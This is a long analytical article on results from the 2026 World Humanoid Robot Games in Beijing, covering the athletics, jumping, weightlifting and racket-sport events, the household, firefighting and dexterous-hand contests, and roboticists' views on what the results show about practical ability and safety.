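Omni may have run faster than its recorded 45.66 seconds, because that time includes a penalty. 快科技 reports that the team had hoped to beat 43.03 seconds and missed because of the penalty, which would mean the penalty added more than 2.6 seconds. Under the 2025 rules, the penalty for leaving the lane and interfering with another robot was five seconds. If Omni was penalised for that, it ran the distance in 40.66 seconds. Two other X-Humanoid teams ran 44.80 and 46.02 seconds in the same final, but each received a 30-second penalty and dropped behind a robot that had taken 48.47.

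### A relay without a baton

The sprint winners probably lacked hands, as Scott Walter told Live Science, but the relay did not require any. The state broadcaster's *看机器人表演“无实物”接力赛* (2026) explains that there was no baton and that two robots completed an exchange when any parts of their bodies overlapped within a 30-metre zone. A handless Ultra could therefore take part, which fits the Live Science photograph of a Tiangong Ultra team in the final.

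Of the 22 teams that entered the 4 × 100 metres relay, only Tiangong completed a valid race and reached the final. It won in 2:20.79, almost the same time a single Ultra needed for 1,500 metres. Four robots each running 100 metres in about 10 seconds would take 40 seconds, so the team presumably lost the other 100 seconds by slowing down or waiting at the exchanges. Jamaica's human record is 36.84 seconds, about a quarter of Tiangong's time, even though human sprinters also have to pass a baton at high speed.

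The robots were slow over obstacles too. Tianjiao finished the 400-metre obstacle race in 4:11.44, an average of 1.6 metres per second, which is a brisk walking pace, even though the rules allowed remote control. Guo Yijie told Zhang and Chen that the hardest part was controlling the robot's whole body in response to what it perceived. He said that falls were normal and that the team trained its robots to get back up. The nearest human event is the 400-metre hurdles, which the best men run only about three seconds slower than the flat 400 metres. The obstacles were different, so the times cannot be compared directly.

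### The high jump

The two heights in the news reports come from different days. Tiangong Ultra jumped 2.8843 metres in a demonstration at the opening ceremony on 22 August, according to *视频｜远超人类，机器人跳高跳出2.8843米* (王, 2026). It then won the final on 25 August with 3.40 metres, and Ultras took the first four places, according to the business magazine Caixin. *로봇 제자리 높이뛰기 최고성적 3.4미터 달성* (2026), from China's international radio service, CRI, names Tianzhuo as the winning team. Live Science lists only the earlier height, while People's Daily Online's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) gives the later one.

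Many reports compared the robot with Javier Sotomayor, who cleared 2.45 metres in 1993 with a run-up. He took off from one foot, which let him turn some of his forward speed into height, and arched backwards over the bar. 钛媒体's *超越人类最好成绩，中国机器人原地起跳2.88米* repeats a state television bulletin that wrongly called 2.45 metres the best human jump from a two-footed standing start.

王 gives the human record for a standing jump as about 1.6 metres. That is close to Ray Ewry's winning 1.655 metres in the 1900 Olympic standing high jump, but it is probably too low for an all-time best. The Swedish jumper Rune Almén is usually credited with 1.90 metres in 1980. The robot's 3.40 metres is nearly twice Almén's height but only 39 per cent above Sotomayor's running jump, so the correct comparison, with standing jumps, favours the robot more.

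The robot and human heights may not measure the same thing. People have to clear a bar, which officials normally set at a whole number of centimetres. Results such as 2.8843 metres, or last year's 95.641 centimetres, look more like readings from cameras or sensors. The organisers probably measured how far the feet, or some other point on the body, rose. The 2025 figure cannot be the height the robot's head reached, because almost any humanoid is taller than 96 centimetres.

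If the organisers measured the height of the feet, and the robot gained 0.6 metres by tucking up its legs, its body rose about 2.8 metres, which takes a take-off speed of about 7.4 metres per second. A person who clears 1.90 metres from a standing start needs only about 4.4 metres per second, because their centre of gravity starts about a metre above the ground and rises only about another metre. The robot's jump would then be even further beyond human ability than the published heights suggest. If the organisers measured the highest point of a raised arm, however, most of the robot's advantage would disappear.

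### The long jump

In the long jump, by contrast, the winner fell almost a metre short of the human record. Tianjiao won with 7.97 metres, according to 新华网's *2026世界人形机器人运动会赛况* (2026), while Mike Powell jumped 8.95 metres in 1991. Ultras took the first four places in this event too.

Beijing Daily compares this year's jumps of over 7 metres with a best of 1.25 metres in 2025, but Beijing Youth Daily calls the long jump a new event. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 robots jumped from a standing start and the 2026 robots had a run-up. 深圳新闻网 also reports a standing long jump of 4.83 metres by Ultra, which would be a better comparison for last year's 1.25 metres. The best human standing jump is about 3.7 metres. No other report confirms the 4.83-metre jump, so it deserves less weight than the other results.

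If the 7.97-metre jump did have a run-up, it shows how hard it is to combine running fast with jumping high, even for a robot that could already do both. A body that rises 2.8 metres stays in the air for about 1.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second, well within Ultra's range, it would travel 15 metres in that time, while a 7.97-metre jump at that speed needs only 0.8 seconds in the air. Ultra could apparently use only part of its jumping power when running fast, perhaps because the take-off foot touches the ground so briefly.

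### Lifting 16 kilograms

Weightlifting produced the weakest result by human standards. TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026) reports that a joint team from X-Humanoid and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the heavy class with 16 kilograms. The class was for robots weighing 40 to 80 kilograms, so the winner lifted between a fifth and two-fifths of its own weight. The best men in that weight range can lift around 200 kilograms overhead.

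The basic task was similar. According to 新京报's *机器人赛场炫技 练的都是真本事* (2026), a robot had to grip the barbell with its hands, raise it overhead and hold it steady for two seconds. The lift failed if the robot's torso, an arm or a knee touched the platform. Wen Han, an engineer on the winning team, called the hands the most fragile part under load. The team changed the robot's training to stop the arms from pulling in ways that might break them.

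Ten teams entered the heavy class, and 新京报 describes one robot propping up the barbell with its head and another toppling out of the competition area. Randolph (2026) adds in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that one robot crashed into the judges' table.

### Tennis and table tennis

In racket sports, every shot from the opponent changes the task, whereas a sprinting robot can rehearse the same straight line many times and can normally ignore the robot in the next lane. Randolph singled out the tennis robot for praise because it could anticipate unpredictable moves and adapt.

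That robot, Xingzai from the Chinese company Galbot, played the former Chinese tennis star Zheng Jie at the opening ceremony. People's Daily Online reports that it made its own decisions, and that after a fall it got up and carried on playing. Galbot had trained the robot's software through millions of rounds of simulated tennis. This was the only one of these events in which a robot faced a human opponent directly. But it was an exhibition, and a professional can easily hit balls that a weaker player can return, so the match is weak evidence of how Xingzai would cope with an opponent trying to beat it.

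In the table tennis, robots competed only against each other. The 12 teams had less than three months to prepare, and the rules banned remote control and preset movements. All the teams used the same 1.73-metre humanoid, so the matches compared their software, whereas on the track stronger joints explained much of the progress.

Tang Minqin, who headed the event's organising committee, told Zhang and Chen that a robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a stroke and swing. A ball moving at 9 metres per second crosses the 2.74-metre table in that time. The robot has to allow for the bounce in its prediction and keep its balance while its arm moves. If it swings 15 milliseconds late, the ball will have travelled another 14 centimetres or so, nearly the width of a bat.

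The robots managed forehand and backhand rallies but also misjudged shots and missed the ball entirely, according to 新京报. In the fighting contests, Zhang and Chen watched some robots get up after a knockdown, fail to find their opponents and wander out of the arena.

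## How robots did at practical tasks

Several of the 21 scenario contests took place away from the arena, in a hotel, a library, a smart apartment and a fire station. Eight of the 21 tested only the robots' hands. The other 13 simulated jobs in nine settings, which The Beijing News (新京报) lists as homes, hotels, industry, emergency response, libraries, supermarkets, offices, parks and vehicle charging.

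The organisers took the tasks from real jobs. They consulted people in commercial services, landscaping inspection and emergency rescue before designing the events, Liu Weiliang, deputy head of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, said in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). The supermarket contest copies a night shift, in which a worker restocks shelves, packs delivery orders and puts misplaced goods back.

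### Half marks for remote control

Robots had to act autonomously in nearly all the sports events, but in the scenario contests teams could also have an operator control their robot remotely, for example with a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. The judges halved the scores of remotely controlled robots.

Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that 38 teams entered the housework contest, which was scored out of 300 points. Tidying the living room was worth 75 points, folding clothes 100, and washing and hanging laundry 125. Robots lost points for collisions, dropped items and crossing boundaries. If a person intervened at any stage, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled.

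Suppose a robot earns 60 points for tidying, 70 for folding and 80 for laundry, then loses 10 for dropping things, leaving 200. It keeps all 200 if it worked alone, but gets 100 if an engineer stepped in once to free a trapped sleeve. A flawless remote-controlled run would get 150.

Help therefore benefits a team only if it more than doubles the robot's score. For example, if a robot is stuck on 60 points and an operator brings the total up to 200, the team earns 100. Help cannot benefit a robot that has more than 150 points, since even a perfect run with help earns only 150.

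The weighting should have encouraged autonomy, but most teams still chose remote control as the safer option, according to Galbot, the company whose robot played tennis against Zheng Jie. Li Keying, a student on a joint team from Renmin University and X-Humanoid, told the Chinese edition of Beijing Daily that more teams competed autonomously than last year, which could be true even if most still used remote control.

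Because the rule limits remote-controlled robots to half marks, a win by one means that no autonomous robot in that contest scored more than half.

The table shows the winners of six of the longer contests. A dash means that reports give no answer.

| Contest | Tasks | Time limit | Winner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housework | Tidy up, fold clothes, do the laundry | 30 min | Galbot | Autonomous |
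| Restaurant | Serve food with tongs, heat it, fill a cup | – | Galbot | Autonomous |
| Supermarket | Pack an order, restock, return misplaced goods | 20 min | Galbot | Autonomous |
| Library | Collect returns, shelve them, correct misplaced books | 30 min | AgiBot | Probably autonomous |
| Firefighting | Identify hazards, shut valves, put out a fire | 30 min | AgiBot | Probably remote |
| Hotel | Move luggage, restock a room, make the bed | 30 min | – | – |

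### Housework

In the housework contest, a voice prompt announced a parcel at some point during the chores. The robot had to stop, bring the parcel inside, then resume what it had been doing.

Galbot says its robot did the tasks autonomously, finished early and scored 305 points. The robot picked objects off the floor, recognised a wallet and carried it through a narrow doorway to its proper place, and folded tops and trousers. The judges then made teams reproduce their robots' skills to rule out cheating, allowing up to five attempts. Galbot says its robot passed on the first.

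A score of 305 is above the maximum on Tao's 300-point scale. Galbot describes it as close to full marks, so the scale used must have gone above 305, perhaps because the parcel or an early finish earned extra points. Galbot also counts 16 competing teams, while Tao counts 38. Most likely, 38 teams entered and 16 reached the final.

The runner-up was a joint team from Harbin Engineering University and the materials company Swancor. *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩* (赵, 2026) reports that its robot, the Qiyuan H1, also completed every task autonomously. Seven master's students worked on the robot, and the team prepared for just over three months. The robot ran its AI model on board, so it did not need a network connection.

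At least two robots seem to have completed a long series of chores in a real apartment without help. The evidence comes mainly from the company and the university themselves, although the judges' repeat test makes Galbot's result more credible.

At the 2025 Games, one robot took more than 17 minutes to throw away nine pieces of rubbish. In 2026, the two best housework robots tidied a room, folded clothes, did the laundry and fetched a parcel in no more than 30 minutes. The tasks were different, and comparing the best robots of 2026 with a single slow one from 2025 exaggerates the improvement, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

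### Restaurant, supermarket, library and hotel

In the restaurant contest, a robot had to pick up model buns and pastries with tongs, put them in a microwave, turn the timer to five minutes and fill a cup with hot water. Xinhua reports that a robot lost points if the timer was off by more than a minute. It could also lose points for spilling too much of the drink. According to Galbot, teams could not attach the tongs to the robot's hand, so the robot had to hold them and control how hard it squeezed.

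Sixteen teams took part. 北京日报 confirms that Galbot's team won with the fastest autonomous run that completed all three parts, and Galbot gives the time as 6 minutes 55 seconds.

Galbot says it also took gold, silver and bronze in the supermarket contest. The order, the gaps on the shelves and the positions of the misplaced goods changed from run to run, and some products looked like the ones the robot needed. Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, told the state radio channel 中国之声 that the main challenge was doing all three jobs in a row. Nobody reset the robot between them, so it had to judge whether it had finished one before starting the next.

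AgiBot's G2 robot won the library contest. 紫牛新闻, a news service from Nanjing, reports that the team had made a detailed map of the library beforehand and marked the important positions on it. The robot used this map to plan its route and an open-source vision model to read the labels on the books. The same method could work in a real library, where shelves rarely move, but a home is harder to map in advance because people leave things in different places every day.

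The hotel contest is the least well documented. Xinhua reported that more than ten teams took part, but reports do not name the winner or give the number of teams that finished. 新京报 reported that a robot had to load two suitcases and two bags onto a trolley, push it to the right room, unload it and return the trolley. It then had to bring a towel, two pairs of slippers and two bottles of water to the room, straighten the bed, and put two dirty towels and a piece of rubbish into the correct bins. Judges gave more points for neat work, so finishing in time did not guarantee a high score.

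Zhang Yizhuo, from another joint Renmin University and X-Humanoid team, said the real hotel's narrow corridors made it hard for a robot to manoeuvre with the luggage. This problem might not have arisen in a mock-up built for the contest.

### Firefighting

The clearest record of failure is from the firefighting contest. Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, reports that only three of the 12 teams that ran on 16 August finished. Sun does not give results for the other 11 of the 23 teams.

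Each robot had 30 minutes for three tasks. First, it had to find two simulated hazardous substances and send back images showing what they were. Then it had to find and close three open valves of different types. Finally, it had to locate a real fire, pick up an extinguisher and put the fire out.

The organisers held the contest at a real fire station rather than in a mock-up room, partly outdoors and in the rain. The rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise objects. A robot from UniX AI, which makes robots for practical work, finished in time, but it moved more slowly than human firefighters and needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher. Its team had programmed it to try up to three times and to stop once it detected white smoke.

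X-Humanoid's Tiangong team completed only one of the three tasks. Jin Chenran, who represented the team, said its engineers could use data from such failures to find out why a robot had not recognised an object or had chosen the wrong path.

AgiBot's G2 won this contest too. The extinguisher weighed 4.5 to 5 kilograms, more than most humanoids' grippers can lift, so the team fitted the robot's wrist with a part that could hook it. The robot set the extinguisher down in a tilted holder on its wheeled base. 紫牛新闻 also describes a virtual-reality system that translated an operator's body movements into commands for the robot, so a person probably controlled it.

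If so, no autonomous robot can have scored more than half marks in this contest. That doesn't quite fit UniX AI's run, because a programmed limit on attempts suggests that its robot was working alone. The robot may have lost many points during the run, or an operator may have helped with other parts.

These failures differ from the crashes in the 100 metres. The reported difficulties were with recognising objects, choosing a route and using the hands. Sun saw several firefighting robots with wheels instead of feet, and wheels make balance much less of a problem.

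### Eight tests for the hands

The dexterous-hand events were new in 2026. Robots had to assemble parts with a power screwdriver, weigh powder, build with blocks, hammer nails, open bottles, unpack boxes, pick up beans with tweezers and connect cables. The events attracted an average of 51 entries each, but only 7 to 17 teams reached each final, according to a second report in 紫牛新闻.

北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026) reports that autonomous teams won four of the eight dexterous-hand golds, for power tools, powder, blocks and beans. The other four therefore went to teams that used remote control.

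In the cable-connection event, a robot had five minutes to connect eight USB plugs, for one point each, according to 央视网's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会线缆连接预赛完赛 14支队伍进入决赛* (2026). Fourteen of the 24 preliminary teams reached the final. The weighting halved a remote-controlled robot's score, so connecting all eight plugs would earn it 4 points. A remote-controlled team won, so if the final used the same scoring, no autonomous robot in it can have connected more than four plugs.

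Autonomous robots did much better at driving screws. The team from LinkerBot, a company that makes robot hands, won the power-tool event by driving 18 screws in five minutes without help, or about one every 17 seconds, according to People's Daily Online. The team's robot had done poorly in the preliminary round because the engineers had not allowed for the lighting in the hall. They retrained its vision software to cope with flicker and glare, and by the final it could work with the main lights off, using only its own lamp.

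Results in the bean contest varied widely. A remote-controlled robot, Prime U, moved three beans in five minutes during the preliminaries, 北京日报 reported. It had 60 degrees of freedom, but its team had entered nearly all the hand events and had not trained specifically for any of them. A student from Beijing Jiaotong University, also using remote control, moved 33 beans in the preliminaries and 71 in the final a week later. Her team had changed how the robot held the tweezers and adjusted its software.

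Those 71 beans earned only bronze. If the judges halved the count, the score was 35.5, and an autonomous robot could have beaten it with 36 beans.

In the powder contest, robots had to spoon out 20 grams of salt to within half a gram, and the fastest won. *多一勺少一勺都不行！看灵巧手机器人如何拿捏“20克”粉末称量* (李, 2026) describes the contest as a test of touch and of how quickly a robot can adjust. The chief referee, Wang Shilong, said the autonomous robots did better than expected, especially with powder.

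AgiLink, which AgiBot spun off in January, used its OmniHand to win every hand event except the power-tool one. The hand has 16 degrees of freedom, fewer than the 19 to 23 that Beijing Daily gives for most high-end robot hands. A human hand has about 25. Extra joints evidently mattered less than how well a team could control the ones it had. AgiLink says the Wuhan University team, which used the OmniHand to weigh powder, trained with the same hand for more than three weeks without breaking it.

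### How Tianyi 2.0 did

According to Tao, X-Humanoid entered its wheeled robot, Tianyi 2.0, in all the scenario contests. It can raise and lower its body between 130 and 165 centimetres to reach a towel rail or the floor beside a bed. It runs for more than two hours on a charge.

Reports do not give the Tianyi's placings, but it won none of the five longer contests whose winners are known. Galbot and AgiBot won those golds. The Tiangong team's robot that completed one of three firefighting tasks was probably also a Tianyi. In the powder preliminaries, a joint team from X-Humanoid and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications operated a Tianyi by remote control.

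X-Humanoid therefore seems to have been much further ahead in running than in practical work. This judgement would be slightly weaker if X-Humanoid won a silver or bronze in a less widely reported contest, or if a Tiangong Ultra won the five-part contest, as UBTech says it did.

### Why handling objects is hard

The practical contests require a robot to identify objects, position its hands accurately, apply the right amount of force and recover from mistakes without help, according to CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026), a Reuters report from the opening weekend.

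Positioning the hand is hard because small errors at the shoulder become large ones at the fingertips. With a 0.7-metre arm, a one-degree error at the shoulder puts the hand about 12 millimetres off target. The LinkerBot team had to line up the screwdriver with the screw to within 0.1 millimetres, which would require the shoulder of the same arm to be accurate to less than a hundredth of a degree. Teams compensate by having the robot look at the target again as its hand approaches and correct the remaining error. This works only if the camera has a clear view, which is why poor lighting caused so much trouble.

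Sprinting requires much less precision than practical tasks such as plugging in a cable. Tiangong Ultra's navigation was accurate to within centimetres, which is enough to stay in a lane more than a metre wide but too coarse for inserting a plug.

Getting the force right is harder still, because a camera cannot measure it. A robot has to grip an object firmly enough to hold it without crushing it, and the right force can change during the task. If two fingers hold an empty 10-gram paper cup, and the coefficient of friction between finger and cup is 0.5, each finger has to press with about 0.1 newtons, which equals the cup's weight. Once the cup holds 200 millilitres of water, each finger has to press with about 2.1 newtons, or 21 times as much. Using that force from the start might buckle the empty cup.

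People feel an object begin to slip and tighten their grip without thinking. Some robot hands now have hundreds of pressure-sensing points in each finger to detect slips and adjust their grip. Robots also have to measure when a screw is tight, which a person can feel. Chen Guodong of the LinkerBot team said its robot adjusted the turning force in real time to tighten the screw fully without stripping the thread.

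Cloth and cable are difficult for robots to handle because they change shape. The position of a rigid object such as a bottle can be described with six numbers, three for where it is and three for which way it is turned. But even a crude model of a shirt, a grid of 20 by 20 points, needs 1,200 numbers, and they all change when the robot lifts a corner. Fung, who teaches robotics at Cardiff Metropolitan University, adds in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that part of a garment is usually out of sight. A shirt may be inside out, or a sleeve may be trapped underneath something.

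Plugging in a cable is difficult because the cable is flexible and the task requires precision. The robot has to turn the plug the right way, line it up with the socket and push it in. If the robot holds the cable too far behind the plug, the cable bends and the plug does not move. Wang Shilong noted that some robots used only one hand although the rules allowed two, which slowed them down.

Recovering from mistakes matters most in long tasks. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each 95 per cent of the time, it completes the chore only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If it can notice each failure and try once more with the same chance of success, it completes the chore about 95 per cent of the time. Allowing a second attempt can therefore raise the completion rate more than a considerable improvement in skill would.

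The robot has to notice the failure first, though. UniX AI's robot looked for white smoke, which is much more obvious than a badly folded sleeve. A robot also can't undo some mistakes, such as spilling a drink.

### What a win at the Games is worth

"Performance on the field itself provides evidence of commercial viability," city official Liu Weiliang told Xinhua. China Daily's *Robots rapidly adapt to real-world tasks* (2026) described the Games as showing rapid advances, with robots completing increasingly complex work.

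Others involved were more cautious. Zhao Weidong, deputy director of the organising committee's office, told Sun that many of the simulated operations "may still be at an early stage". Gong Xiao said autonomous robots had done better in the preliminaries than many expected, but that a small change in an object's material, softness or angle could still lead them to make the wrong decision.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, made a similar point about generalisation, a robot's ability to do a task with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar places. He told Xinhua that AI models can succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time in controlled settings with enough training data, but that their performance can fall sharply when the object or surroundings change. He called this the industry's biggest bottleneck, and he has little reason to exaggerate it because he sells humanoid robots. He expects that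 within two to ten years, a robot will be able to do about 80 per cent of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place.

Fung, who has no connection to the Games, writes that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from sorting clothes for different programmes to drying, folding and ironing them. Galbot's win is consistent with this, because the contest covered only part of that process and teams knew the task list in advance. A robot also had to succeed only twice, once in the contest and once in the judges' check, whereas a reliable robot would succeed day after day with any load of laundry.

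The Games showed that the best robots can complete these chores, but not how often they would succeed. The organisers could measure this by running each robot 50 times in several unfamiliar homes and publishing how often it finished without help.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports a success rate of about 12 per cent on household tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities. A robot that succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time, with no second attempts, would complete a 20-step chore about as often. The figure is a rough guide, since the activities take place in simulated homes and it does not measure how real robots perform. It also predates the Games, and robot software is improving fast enough that the best systems probably score higher now.

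## Why many roboticists were not impressed

Some of the most widely quoted criticism of the 8.64-second run predates it. Rodney Brooks and Yanran Ding were discussing the Beijing half marathon of April 2026 when they were interviewed for Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Four months later, articles about the sprint reused their comments. Randolph made clear that Brooks's remark dated from April. The Next Web also linked Brooks's comments to an earlier race but didn't date those of Ding and Alan Fern, so readers could easily mistake them for reactions to the sprint.

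Fern did comment on the sprint that week, and more warmly. He helped build Cassie, the robot that set the 2022 record. He told Zhuang that cutting the time from Cassie's 24.73 seconds to Tiangong Ultra's 9.39 in four years was an "enormous achievement", but he doubted that it meant much outside the stadium.

| Roboticist | Position | Event discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks | Emeritus professor at MIT, co-founder of iRobot, head of Robust.AI | April half marathon |
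| Yanran Ding | Assistant professor at the University of Michigan | April half marathon |
| Alan Fern | Professor at Oregon State University | Both |
| Jonathan Hurst | Professor at Oregon State University, co-founder of Agility Robotics | Both |
| Michael Milford | Professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) | August Games |
| Jonathan Roberts | Professor at QUT | August Games |
| Scott Walter | Research director at the investment fund RoboStrategy | August Games |

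Three of the critics have a commercial interest. Brooks and Hurst founded companies that make warehouse robots, so both gain if customers value useful work over speed. Walter's employer sells investors a stake in robotics companies and benefits from enthusiasm about the industry. His criticism is more persuasive because it goes against that interest.

### A track the robots already knew

The 100-metre robots had a map of the hall, a straight lane and nothing in their way. Fern said the robots that ran the half marathon without a pilot were autonomous, but only in the way early lane-following self-driving cars were. He calls this specialised autonomy. He would have found it scientifically interesting to see a robot in "a brand-new location", such as a crowded market, where it had to squeeze through tight spaces without hitting anyone.

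His argument applies even more strongly to the sprint, which tested almost none of what the April half marathon did. The April course had more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). China Daily (2026) reports that the autonomous robots also had to avoid moving obstacles. TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) describes "a clear jump in autonomous performance" over the full 21 kilometres.

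Tiangong Ultra held its course by using a stored map instead of track markings. *What 9.39 seconds says about human ingenuity* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, praised the robot for not relying on the markings. That is a real improvement, but the robot would not have a map of an unfamiliar building.

Brooks made a similar complaint about the half marathon, but overstated it. "People just do a marathon," he said. "They don't know where the track is." Human runners also follow a marked course, usually with stewards, but unlike the robots, most of them could run just as well through a town they had never visited.

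The criticism about remote control does not apply to the August event. Scientific American reported that only 38 per cent of entries in the April half-marathon ran autonomously, and The Next Web cited the figure after the sprint to support Brooks. The figure comes from registrations, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) published almost four weeks before the half-marathon. On the day, the organiser Beijing E-Town put the share at about 40 per cent, according to Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026), and China Daily put it at more than 40 per cent.

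China Daily reports that the top three robots all navigated by themselves. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but the 20 per cent penalty for remote control raised its time to about 57:59. The autonomous winner's 50:26 was only about 4 per cent slower than the Honor robot's time before the penalty, so navigating by itself did not slow it much.

Robots had to run the August 100 metres autonomously, a new requirement that Beijing Municipal Government (2026) had announced four days after the half marathon. The old criticism about human control would have been fair at the first Games, where technicians guided robots through the 400 and 1,500 metres with handheld devices, according to Xinhua's *2025 World Humanoid Robot Games push tech innovation boundaries in the arena* (2025). Fern's objection still applies, because a robot can run without human control and still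 depend on a map.

Hurst told AP that the real measure of progress would be humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and producing economic value. This would test endurance, reliability and cost, none of which matters much in a nine-second race. But engineers can map a warehouse in advance too, so a robot could pass Hurst's test and still be unable to navigate Fern's market.

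### Hard for people, easier for robots

People tend to judge a feat by how hard it would be for them. Ding called this a "cognitive bias" and said it makes beating humans over a half marathon look harder than folding laundry, although laundry is harder for robots.

The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly observed in the 1980s that it was easier to program a computer to play draughts well than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. But running has since become much easier for robots, partly because engineers can simulate a foot landing on a flat track accurately enough for a policy to practise millions of strides. Simulating a crumpled shirt or a slipping plate is much harder. If simulators improve, or robots learn well enough from real examples, laundry could become easier too.

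Jonathan Roberts, writing just after the Games, called the sprint a great engineering achievement. But he thought sending people to the Moon was easier than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher. He also said that robots making tea in your kitchen or properly cleaning a cat's litter tray were "currently science fiction".

Roberts points to the number of things that can go wrong when a robot handles a plate. The robot has to see the plate, work out how to grip it, find a space for it and plan the next move, and the plate may slip at any point. He thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. A sprinting robot has to correct its balance many times a second, but its goal never changes.

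"Science fiction" is too strong a description of household robots in general. At the same Games, Galbot's robot completed a series of chores in a real apartment, apparently without help. Roberts's points about reliability and "your own kitchen" are stronger, because the contest didn't really test either. He also acknowledged that useful home robots might be closer than people think, given how much money is going into humanoids.

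### One performance and general ability

Brooks has argued for nearly a decade that people confuse performance with competence. When a person runs a half marathon, we can infer something about their balance, perception and resilience. He said we can't infer the same from a robot's run, but one impressive performance "fools us into thinking" that the robot has a human's general competence.

The inference works for people because their physical abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can run 100 metres in ten seconds can almost certainly stop, turn around, climb stairs and carry a chair. Engineers can build a robot with one of these abilities and none of the others. Tiangong Ultra ran faster than any human and then could not stop, so it illustrates Brooks's point even better than the half marathon did.

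Fern was more impressed by Galbot's tennis robot, because it had to respond to something unpredictable. The tennis robot partly meets the objection about familiar tracks, but not Brooks's objection, since a robot that can return a serve may be unable to pick the ball up from under a bench.

Milford told Zhuang that most of the sports at the Games "don't directly translate" into usefulness around the house. He described the robots as capable in specific and "somewhat contrived" events. That is a fair description of the 100 metres, but the Games also included 21 scenario contests, whose results are a better guide to household work.

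### Whether a robot like this could work near people

Brooks's harshest comment about the half marathon was that nothing in it was useful for any application "because it shows no safety at all". He said a robot running safely through a crowd would have been "amazing", but the robots were "nowhere near that".

The August crashes are weak evidence for his view, because they show little about whether the robot could walk safely around a factory. A robot at work would rarely need to sprint, and stopping is much easier at low speed. At a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second, a robot with good grip could stop in about 14 centimetres, compared with roughly 18 metres at Tiangong Ultra's top speed.

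A fall is the bigger danger there. *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, a 2025 Ars Technica article, reports Brooks's calculation that a full-sized humanoid falls with eight times as much kinetic energy as a robot half its size, because doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight.

He may have underestimated the difference. Eight times is correct if both robots hit the ground at the same speed, but the larger one also falls twice as far. The energy of a fall from standing is mass × gravity × height, so a robot with eight times the mass and twice the height falls with 16 times the energy.

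A 75-kilogram robot with its centre of gravity 0.9 metres above the floor has about 660 joules of gravitational potential energy, compared with about 84 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at 1.5 metres per second. It could therefore do far more harm by falling on someone than by bumping into them.

Two-legged robots also cannot rely on the usual emergency stop, which cuts the power. This safely stops most factory machines, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright and collapses without power. It needs another way to get safely to the ground, and has to use it before it loses its balance.

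Even rare falls add up in a large fleet. If a robot falls once in every 1,000 hours of work, a company running 100 of them for 16 hours a day will see an average of 1.6 falls a day. The Games could not provide a useful estimate of the fall rate in ordinary work, because the robots ran for only seconds or minutes at a time and the organisers kept people out of their way.

Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to operate safely in a warehouse, which suggests how hard the problem is. Hurst was more patient with the half-marathon robots than Brooks was. He said that complaining about what they couldn't yet do was like looking at the first cars and objecting that they didn't fly.

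### Engineering without a scientific breakthrough

Fern has described the Chinese races similarly since they began. In April 2025 he called the first half marathon "more of a hardware endurance demonstration" than an artificial intelligence one, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A year later, he credited the faster times to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". After Tiangong Ultra's opening heat, he told Zhuang that gains in these sports came mostly from better hardware and refined controls.

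Hurst dates the scientific advance to 2021, when Cassie ran five kilometres outdoors. He believes it was the first two-legged robot to control its own running gait outdoors using reinforcement learning. He said perhaps six people in robotics realised what had happened. Five years later, teams around the world were reproducing the approach at a fraction of the cost.

X-Humanoid's own account is largely consistent with this. Guo considers stronger joints the key upgrade, and according to the Xinhua commentary, progress on this scale rarely comes from a single breakthrough. The main disagreement is over how much such progress matters.

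Ding seems to have underestimated how much the hardware could improve. In April, Ding said that "the limit is no longer the hardware", and that motors were already good enough for short runs, though cooling was the bottleneck over longer ones. Four months later, X-Humanoid beat Bolt largely by fitting stronger, faster joints. Ding may still be right about chores, where the best robots struggle mainly with perception and handling objects.

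Fern compared the sprint to Formula One, where people admire the engineering and some of it eventually reaches other vehicles, but nobody treats every faster lap as "a revolution in transportation". He added that beating Bolt did not mean the robot had surpassed humans at locomotion in general.

The analogy is useful but understates the pace of change. Formula One is a mature sport in which teams compete over fractions of a second, whereas the winning robot's actual time fell by about two-thirds in a year. That is more like the early years of motor racing, when racing cars and road cars were both improving quickly. Still, those early racing cars could steer and brake, and many were similar to cars that people could buy.

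Milford used self-driving cars to explain why useful robots might take much longer. Three or four decades ago, he said, a self-driving car could already cross a continent on highways, but only recently has the technology become safe enough for wide use. In a well-known example from 1995, a car steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip across the United States while researchers from Carnegie Mellon University worked the accelerator and brake. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

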